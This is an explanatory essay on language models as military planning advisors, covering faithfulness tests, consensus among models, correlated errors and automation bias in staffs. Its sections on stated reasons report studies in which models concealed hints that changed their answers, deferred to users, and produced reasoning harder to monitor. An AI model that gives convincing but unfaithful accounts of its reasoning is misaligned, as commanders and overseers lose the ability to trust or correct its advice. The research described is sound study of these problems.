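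At the Marine Command and Staff College, a few students used language models in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. An account in War on the Rocks reports that the tools sometimes supported creative thinking, but that group dynamics or other planners' expertise could lead the team to set them aside. It recommends making them a regular part of the team's work. None of this yet shows that teams with a model produce better strategies. Even Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, which argues for much wider use, says there is too little comparative evidence to guide doctrine or purchasing.

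A machine opponent is useful only if it can behave like different enemies. The simulated pacifists and sociopaths in Lamparth and colleagues' study acted much alike. A staff that practised against such a program could be well prepared for one kind of leader and surprised by another. The newer models Payne tested differed from each other, so a staff might get more variety by using several models than by giving one model several personalities. Human officers who play the enemy have a similar problem, since most of them have never met the leaders they are imitating.

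However many options they have, commanders still have to decide which objectives matter most. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that language models make it easier to produce adequate plans, but that campaigns usually fail because nobody has set priorities among objectives that can't all be met. A plan that covers everything can hide this lack of priorities, since a reader may not notice that it doesn't specify what to give up.

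A model playing the opponent's staff might list six ways to interpret the tankers' arrival, including one the commander's own staff had missed. It couldn't reliably estimate how likely the opponent was to choose each interpretation. But the list might prompt the commander to announce the move in advance as an exercise, or to keep the bombers at home, so that the opponent would have less reason to expect an attack.

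## Whether a machine's stated reasons can be trusted

A language model can write equally convincing reasons for moving tankers forward and for leaving them at home. A commander who asks why it recommends a plan will therefore nearly always get a convincing answer, but that answer may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Researchers have found ways to measure how often this happens. Some military writers think the problem can't be solved and want commanders to rely on agreement between machines rather than on their stated reasons.

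### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. Suppose the major types the river problem into a planning program and adds that the commander would like to go tonight. The program recommends crossing tonight. Its stated reason is that the brigade would then have four hours to prepare before the enemy's reserves arrive. This explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is right. But if the program would have recommended waiting without the major's remark, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that changed the recommendation. Citing the commander's apparent preference would be more faithful, but no commander would accept that as a reason to cross.

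To test for this, the major can delete the remark, change nothing else, and give the program the problem again in a new conversation. She needs to run both versions many times, because the program can give different answers to the same question. If it recommends tonight in 17 runs out of 20 with the remark and in 6 out of 20 without it, the remark clearly affects the recommendation. She can then read the reasons given in those 17 runs and count how many mention the remark.

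The test works only for factors that somebody thinks of removing, and it can miss even those. If the remark and the enemy's reserves are each enough to produce the recommendation, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and the major could wrongly conclude that neither had any influence.

### What happens when researchers plant a hint

Researchers run the same test on a large scale with multiple-choice questions. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint says which answer a Stanford professor favours.

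In the best-known results from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Six kinds of hint changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so a headquarters can't assume that a bigger model's stated reasons will be more trustworthy.

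The hints closest to the major's remark are those that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged these hints only 53.9 per cent of the time. In a keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If the staff kept only the final answers, the commander would lose most of this evidence. The notes may also become less useful, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

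These percentages are less exact than they look. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also raises a good objection to the whole approach, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that a professor favours B may check her work, find a real mistake and change her answer. If she explains the mistake without mentioning the professor, she has left something out, but she has still given her real reason.

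Planted hints are also artificial, but the problem occurs without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justify answers after the fact when the questions are ordinary. Models trained to reason at length did this less often.

### Whether the reasons help anyone predict the model

Explainable AI tries to make a model's outputs understandable to people. Two of its older tools, LIME and SHAP, build a simple model that imitates a complicated one for inputs close to a particular case. An analyst could use either one to see which features of a photograph made a detector mark a launcher. The explanation comes from the simple model rather than the detector itself, and it is good to the extent that it predicts what the detector will do with slightly different photographs.

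Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply this standard to the reasons that language models give for themselves. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then has to predict how the first will answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

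Score = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent with them, the explanations have added 8 of a possible 30 points, a score of 27 per cent. Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranged from 11 to about 37 per cent. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

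The reasons are worth reading, but most of the uncertainty about what a model will do remains, and sometimes the reasons make predictions worse. In about 7 per cent of cases for the leading models, and up to 15 per cent for the smallest, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a moral dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A commander who liked the stated principle and let the program apply it to a list of targets would misjudge what the program would do.

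The test also has limits. Every question had two possible answers and complete facts, and the predictors were models rather than people. An explanation of a divisional plan has to cover far more.

### Asking what would change the answer

One of the five questions for an advisor was what would change its recommendation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on a version of this question. In one task, a model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. It then had to alter those details so that its prediction would change. The researchers gave it the altered details in a new conversation to check whether it changed.

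The prediction changed 97 per cent of the time on average, but mostly because the alterations were much larger than necessary. In a similar task about houses, OpenAI's o3 often raised the predicted price above $1.5 million by describing the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four bathrooms. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small, and only 36 per cent of their alterations in the income task changed the prediction.

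For the river crossing, the first kind of answer might be that the program would recommend waiting if the bridge could carry only ten vehicles an hour. This is true but useless, because the plan fails at any rate below 100. The second kind might be that the program would recommend waiting if the rate fell from 150 to 140. This is false, because the program would still recommend crossing at 140, but a commander who believed it might call off the crossing at that rate.

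The newest model in the study was o3, which came out in the first half of 2025, so current models may well do better. The staff can also test the program instead of relying on its stated reasons. The major can enter 140, 130, 120 and so on, each time in a new conversation, and see where the recommendation changes. She still has to judge for herself whether it changes at the right point.

### Officers misreport their reasons too

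A natural reply is that people's stated reasons are no more trustworthy than a machine's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Similarly, a staff officer may recommend waiting because the last river crossing went badly, yet sincerely cite a table of bridge capacities as the reason.

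The reply is correct, and it rules out an easy argument against machines, since a commander has never been able to see what actually produced her staff's advice. But questioning a program may not achieve the same thing as questioning an officer.

In both cases she can check whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the plan, even if the explanation isn't faithful. If the figures for the bridge and the enemy's reserves are right, there is a case for crossing tonight, whatever led the advisor to make it. The facts do need checking. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 current models without internet access and found that only about half the legal rules they cited were correct. The others were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Across the models, answers that seemed more relevant also tended to be less accurate.

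Questioning an officer or a program can't establish whether the stated reasons produced the advice. But the commander may know the officer's history, for example that he has been cautious since the last crossing, and she can ask the engineers whether he spoke to them. He can also get into trouble for inventing a measurement. Pressing a program is a poor test, because it may change its answer to agree with her.

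The major can, however, test the program in a way that she could never test an officer. She can give it the same problem twenty times without the remark about the commander's preference, whereas an officer who has heard the remark can't forget it and consider the problem afresh. Questioning is therefore more informative with an officer, but a headquarters that treats the program the same way and only talks to it gives up the better method of rerunning the problem.

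Even if the facts check out, faithfulness matters to the commander, mainly because she may count the advice as a second opinion. If she already leans towards crossing tonight and the program agrees with her, she will probably feel surer. But if it agreed only because of the major's remark, it would have agreed with waiting too, so its agreement is no evidence for either plan. An unfaithful explanation can also hide a consideration she would have rejected, or lead her to expect the wrong advice next time.

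### "Alien Oracles"

Andrew Hill, who holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, think armed forces should stop relying on a machine's explanations for its most important advice. In *Alien Oracles* (2025), they expect advanced AI to find strategies that people wouldn't think of. They argue that the more original a strategy is, the harder a commander will find it to understand, and that a machine asked to explain it will offer something comforting instead. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. A commander would then have to follow advice she doesn't understand or risk defeat by an enemy who follows such advice.

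In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game went against conventional wisdom, and experts at first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the moves that won the game. A human example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. General Ulysses Grant decided to march his Union army deep into Confederate territory, cut loose from his own supply lines and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless and said that an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. Sherman carried out his part anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

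Both examples are weaker than they seem. Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to say exactly what was wrong with it. He and Grant disagreed about a risk, as the commander and her staff did at the river. Grant also had the authority to overrule the objection, whereas a machine would be advising somebody else. Move 37 is closer to what Hill and Blair have in mind, but it looked much like a blunder until the end of the game showed that it was good. Strong Go programs also make real blunders, as KataGo did, and a commander facing an enemy and a river, with only one attempt, has no such quick way to tell a good move from a blunder.

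Still, the experiments with hints support Hill and Blair's claim that a model can give a satisfying explanation that leaves out what mattered, and an officer with ten minutes can't run each problem twenty times. They propose an alternative borrowed from the artillery.

Hill and Blair's first check, "calibration by consensus", applies a method from artillery to AI. Several independently developed systems analyse the same problem, and a recommendation counts as trustworthy if they converge on it. In artillery, two people or computers separately work out the direction and elevation before a gun fires. If one gets an elevation of 312 and the other 313, the results are close enough to fire. If the other gets 352, somebody has made a mistake, and the gun can't be fired until they find it. Neither has to explain the calculation to the officer in charge.

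Their second check, "calibration by disagreement", comes from how gunners correct their aim. Gunners expect the first shell to miss, so an observer reports where it landed and they adjust, firing in earnest once the shells land close enough. In the same way, conflicting recommendations would alert people to bad data or a hidden bias in one of the systems. Only advice that survives both checks would reach the commander without further scrutiny, so people could focus on cases where the machines differ.

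The comparison with gunnery suits the first check better than the second. Gunners who see a shell land 200 metres short know which way to correct and by how much, but a disagreement between two programs shows only that at least one is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. It is also unclear what counts as a close match between plans. Elevations of 312 and 313 are nearly the same, but a plan to cross at nine from one site and a plan to cross at eleven from another could be versions of the same idea or could lead to entirely different battles.

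Even in gunnery, comparing two calculations can't catch an observer's mistake about where the target is. Both calculations will use the wrong location and agree, and the shell will land in the wrong place.

### What three matching answers are worth

A simple case shows the size of that gap. Three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the enemy will attack before morning, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001, and all three are right with a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. They therefore agree in 73 per cent of cases, and only about 0.14 per cent of those shared answers are wrong (0.001 ÷ 0.730), so Hill and Blair's first check works very well on these assumptions.

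Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a shared flaw misleads all three. Perhaps all of them learned from the same histories that this enemy never attacks without a bombardment. To keep each system's overall error rate at 10 per cent, its error rate x in the remaining cases has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10

which makes x about 0.053. The probability that all three are wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or 0.0501. The probability that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.947³, or 0.808. A unanimous answer is now wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, about 40 times as often as before.

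| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 808 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 |
| The systems disagree | 270 | 142 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

Agreement still helps, since 5.8 per cent is lower than the 10 per cent error rate of one system alone. But the systems with the shared flaw agree more often than the independent ones, so their panel would look better to its users. The second check doesn't help with the 50 bad cases, because the systems never disagree in them.

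Adding systems doesn't fix this. With ten systems and the same flaw, 8.3 per cent of unanimous answers would be wrong, because ten systems are less likely than three to all avoid their separate errors, while the flaw would still make all ten wrong whenever it arose. If an enemy found the flaw and could trigger it in half of all cases, 54 per cent of the three systems' unanimous answers would be wrong. This has a precedent in Go, where the ring attack developed against KataGo also worked on other superhuman programs it had never been trained to beat.

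### How often models make the same mistakes

The value of Hill and Blair's proposal therefore depends on how independent real systems are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the three best systems may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

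The strongest evidence that agreement between models is a sign of correctness comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which four models from different companies solved the same problems separately. On a standard set of mathematics problems, they were unanimous 85 per cent of the time, and 99.5 per cent of those answers were correct. Unanimous answers were correct only 76.9 per cent of the time on graduate-level science and 70.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. Agreement was still informative on the science questions, because the panel's usual answer to them was right just 37 per cent of the time. *FORUM* (2026) found something similar for models that locate objects in images. Answers were correct 31 per cent of the time when one model of three supported them, 60 per cent when two did and 85 per cent when all three did.

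Liu also measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families, so switching suppliers helps only a little. By coincidence, the correlation between any two systems in the example with the shared flaw is also 0.47. Liu's formula for predicting a panel's behaviour from its accuracy and correlation assumes that the shared difficulty is spread over many cases rather than concentrated in one flaw. For three systems that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, it predicts that about 4.2 per cent of their unanimous answers will be wrong. This is somewhat lower than the 5.8 per cent in the shared-flaw example, but still 30 times the rate for independent errors.

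Predicting an enemy's next move resembles forecasting more than mathematics, and the results for forecasting look worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions, all since settled, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance that the event would happen. These models are now old, and the measure probably exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because neither could foresee the events, even if they shared no flaw. But a shared tendency to expect that things will happen is a real bias, and polling all three models wouldn't remove it.

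For plans and strategies, there may be no right answer to agree on. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, studied such a task in psychotherapy. Sixteen models each interpreted the same 15 invented patients, and the researchers used the similarity of the texts to calculate an effective number of distinct opinions, which would be 16 if the texts had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical. It averaged 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model, so the 15 extra models added very little. However, texts about one patient in one format will always be fairly similar, and the study doesn't show how much 16 therapists would have differed.

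The same study casts doubt on the second check. The models didn't disagree more about patients whom therapists could reasonably interpret in several ways than about patients with an obvious interpretation. If planning models behave the same way, their disagreements won't reliably show a commander which decisions most need her judgement.

"Alien Oracles" also has difficulty with original plans. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose Move 37 about once in 10,000 games, so a panel of programs trained to imitate human players would have voted it down. Consensus would let a strange and brilliant plan through only if several systems had found it independently. Otherwise, it would favour the plan that everybody, including the enemy, expects.

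### A check that fails in different ways

The arithmetic also suggests that replacing one of the three systems that share a flaw with a less accurate but independent officer would make the panel's agreement more reliable. Suppose the officer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as the machines, but his errors are unrelated to theirs. The probability that both remaining systems are wrong is 0.0526, and the officer is also wrong in a fifth of those cases, which gives 0.0105. The probability that all three are right is 0.853 × 0.8, or 0.682. When all three agree, they are therefore wrong 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for three machines.

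The drawback is that the panel agrees less often, in 69 per cent of cases instead of 86, so people have more disagreements to settle. The officer also has to write down an answer before seeing what the machines recommend. Real officers have read some of the same histories the models were trained on, so their errors would partly overlap. Other independent checks are possible, such as a simulator based on physics instead of text, or a heat reading to compare with a photograph.

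Stated reasons can help here too, even if they are only partly faithful. Liu looked at science questions that all four models got wrong and found that the usual cause was a shared convention, such as giving a quantity in the standard textbook unit. The panel compared only final answers, so it recorded complete agreement. A chemist who read the working could have noticed the unit. Similarly, an intelligence officer who saw three programs all assume that a bombardment comes before an attack could ask what would happen if this time it didn't.

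## How machine advice changes the judgement of staffs and commanders

Advice starts to influence people before they decide whether to accept it, and they can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little. For example, an officer who sees three programs produce the same forecast may never think to ask what assumptions the programs share.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first suggestion to limit the options people consider afterwards. Suppose the planning program's first plan has the division cross at the northern site at nine in the evening. The staff dislikes the plan, moves the start to ten and picks another battalion to lead, but never looks at the southern site. Although nobody has accepted the plan, it has fixed where the division will cross. A colonel's first idea can have the same effect.

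The staff would be showing automation bias if they kept the northern site because the program had terrain data, even after an engineer had reported soft ground there. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also uses the term for handing too much of the thinking to a machine. Researchers call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

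The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable. For example, an intelligence chief might dismiss a correct warning about the enemy's reserves because the program was wrong last week.

Both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame these partly on faulty automated identification and partly on an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

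### The game of 18 July 2025

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame at the US Army War College in which a team seemed to show anchoring and automation bias. The players were taking a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. The game concerned the Pacific, and one team could use Scale AI's Donovan. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using it at the outset.

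As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan wouldn't work. Even then, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Wilcox and Metcalf concede that their evidence is anecdotal. It concerns one team, one plan and one remark. They don't say how long a flawed plan survives when a person proposes it, and half an hour may be normal. The player's remark is better evidence of automation bias than the half-hour is of anchoring, because the flaw was already known when the player deferred to the machine. But the rest of the team had noticed the flaw, so the remark doesn't show how common such deference is.

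### Following wrong advice and refusing good advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, to measure how advice changes people's answers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, then could change it after receiving a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and some rounds included no advice. The researchers described some advisors as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

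People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of the rounds in which an algorithm advised them. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all of them right.

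The advice was often right, so switching could be the correct choice. The rates measure how much people relied on the algorithm, but not whether they relied on it wisely. A separate analysis of participants who had done badly in practice gives better evidence of this. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background.

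Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of a similar age and had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds in which an algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
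| Kept a wrong answer when the algorithm was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages cover all such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill in practice. The published counts also imply that when the algorithm was right and the participant wrong, both groups kept their own answer roughly eight or nine times in ten.

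Refusing good advice was therefore a much more common error, and the cadets were no better at avoiding it. "Algorithm aversion" may be the wrong name for this reluctance, though, because cadets were about as unwilling to change their answers for a human analyst as for an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

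The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, which is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show that their training was the cause. They were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average in the military. A staff reading a forty-page plan has a harder task than a cadet looking at a wing, and may not have formed its own answer before seeing the advice.

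### People and machines together

If people often keep their own wrong answers when a machine is right, a person and a machine together may do worse than the machine alone. Two reviews that combine the results of many experiments suggest that this is common. The first, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), covered 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

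The same researchers' second review covers generative AI, including language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average a gain in speed on one task with a gain in accuracy on another.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
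| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. A loss of 0.35 means that the average combination of person and AI did worse than about 64 per cent of the results from the better of the two working alone. AI usually helps people, but they don't usually get its full benefit. The commander in the earlier example about deferring to experts lost part of her program's benefit in the same way when she overruled it on hunches.

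The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few of the newer experiments tested AI alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular headquarters. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The comparison with AI alone also has limited use when a person must make the decision. A commander can't hand over the river crossing to a program just because it plans well on average, but she can still ask which parts of the work her staff makes worse by interfering. In both comparisons, combinations did better when people and AI had different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments rather than as proof, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

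### What explanations do to reliance

In the 2026 review, people gained more on average from AI that explained its output than from AI that didn't. But this doesn't show that the explanations made people better at rejecting bad advice.

Suppose a program has to choose between two plans and is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, officers accept 70 per cent of its right recommendations and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. They choose the better plan in 68 cases, by accepting 56 right recommendations and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. They now choose the better plan in 76 cases, so the explanations appear to help, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept doubles from 8 to 16.

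If an enemy then learns to deceive the program, so that it is right only half the time, the explanations do harm.

| Better plan chosen, out of 100 | Program right 80 times | Program right 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 65 |
| With explanations | 76 | 55 |

In this example the explanations made officers more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. An explanation that helped them tell good advice from bad would lead them to accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones. Experiments therefore need to report the two acceptance rates separately.

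Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A planning program might therefore do better to show the major the bridge capacity it used and ask her to confirm the figure than to write her a persuasive paragraph.

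### The Taiwan workshop

People don't always defer to a machine. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop about an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, held at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. The participants were experts on technology and the region. When the organisers offered them an AI assistant that would propose military action and explain the likely consequences, they immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did, and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, although armed forces usually buy it to speed them up.

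The assistant was hypothetical, so nobody had to judge an attractive plan on a screen while an opponent waited for the next move. The participants weren't national leaders or serving staffs, and many knew the technology well. The workshop shows what well-informed people think they would ask, while the War College game shows what one team did when it had a plan. Both reactions are believable, and time pressure may determine how a headquarters reacts.

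Participants in the Carnegie workshop also discussed groupthink. A machine might reduce it by suggesting options nobody had raised, but might make it worse if people believed the machine knew everything. One participant compared the machine to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst might keep quiet in front of either. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds the system could gain influence over the others, because its assumptions would be built into the advice. In a divisional headquarters, the section that runs the planning program might likewise gain influence over the engineers.

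### Checking a plan and making one

Having an officer check the machine's plan is not a sufficient safeguard, because she can miss flaws she would have found by making the plan herself. A planner who assigns fuel lorries to battalions one by one discovers a shortage when she runs out of lorries. An officer who receives the finished table sees a lorry beside every battalion, and finds the shortage only if she thinks to add them up and compare the total with the number the division owns. The Donovan plan had a flaw of this kind.

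The planner also remembers the options she rejected. If she ruled out the southern site because of a minefield and then hears that the mines have been cleared, she knows to reconsider the choice. Someone who has only read the plan doesn't know that the mines mattered. War on the Rocks warns that the problem may get worse as models improve, because more polished writing can better hide a weak assumption.

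Checking also has advantages, because people often miss mistakes in their own work that a fresh reader may notice. It is probably best for the checker to rebuild the few parts on which the plan depends, such as the crossing rate and the fuel, instead of reading the whole plan at the same speed.

People also pay less attention when a program is usually right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

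Suppose a program gets 10 plans in 100 wrong and a watchful staff catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. The program then improves until only 2 plans in 100 are wrong, and the staff stops checking. Two bad plans still get through, so the improvement has saved work without making the division safer. If deception later causes the program to get 30 plans in 100 wrong, a staff that still caught four in five would let 6 through, but one that had stopped checking would let through all 30. A reliable program is therefore most dangerous when conditions change, which is also when its past record is least informative.

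A staff that always plans with machines may eventually be unable to plan without them. Pfaff warns that skills, especially mental ones, can decay until they are too difficult to regain when people need them. Wilcox and Metcalf worry most about the judgement that officers build up over a career. There is little direct evidence about staffs, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their averages don't show what happens to learning or skill over time. But officers change jobs every few years, so a headquarters could lose the skill even if no individual forgot it, because the people who once planned by hand would move on and their replacements would never have learned.

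### Smaller staffs and weaker officers

These risks matter for the proposal in War on the Rocks to cut the staff who produce information and keep the experienced officers who challenge it. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and emits fewer radio signals, so it is easier to move and harder to find. This is a serious advantage when an enemy is using drones and long-range missiles against command posts.

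The article also describes the risks of a smaller staff. Employing several people who know the same job costs more, but it lets the headquarters keep working if a network link fails or a section chief is killed. A staff with too few analysts might also process enemy decoys efficiently without recognising them as decoys. The article therefore proposes a trial in one headquarters before any wider change.

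A captain learns what a good running estimate looks like partly by writing bad ones. If software takes over junior staff work, the army saves posts now but may have fewer majors in ten years who can tell when a plan is wrong. A trial lasting a few months wouldn't reveal this, but it could at least include days when the network is off and days when the organisers feed the software false reports.

War on the Rocks also says that Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Such documents can show what a buyer hopes for, but not whether the systems work as hoped. The 2026 review gives this hope some support. It found that AI improved people's results most when it was better at the task than they were, so weak planners might gain the most in routine conditions.

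In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the least skilled participants were the most likely to change their answers when an algorithm advised it. Officers who can't make a sound plan are also unlikely to notice the flaws in a machine's plan. A War on the Rocks article concludes that Chinese headquarters that relied on such advice would be an inviting target for deception, and that the United States shouldn't copy the idea.

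### Planning first and asking for criticism

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to think before consulting the machine, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend. The July game shows that delay alone isn't enough. Its organisers had discouraged early use, but the team still turned to Donovan as soon as it could and fixated on the result. The staff should at least have its own written outline, including the resources available, before anyone opens the program.

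Answering before seeing a machine's advice may make people less willing to correct their own mistakes. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered first, and most then kept their own answer even when it was wrong. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether answering first caused this. But people can anchor on their own ideas as well as a machine's. A staff that plans first should therefore compare its plan with the machine's point by point and have someone other than the planner decide which differences matter.

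Another remedy is to have the machine criticise plans instead of proposing them. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest using AI to argue against a preferred strategy and to check that leaders have considered the main alternatives. Staffs and commanders then still do the planning and stay practised at it. This also divides the work between people and the machine, which was associated with better results in the 2026 review.

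Having a language model criticise a plan is slower than having it write one, because the staff still has to do the writing. A model asked for weaknesses will also list some for any plan, good or bad, so officers may learn to ignore the list. The organisers of an exercise could test for this by giving the model some plans with a planted flaw and some without, and counting how often it finds the flaw and how often it raises a serious objection to a sound plan. For something like a lorry shortage, an ordinary spreadsheet that prevents users from assigning more lorries than exist would be cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

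### Training, certificates and displayed uncertainty

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defence. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it.

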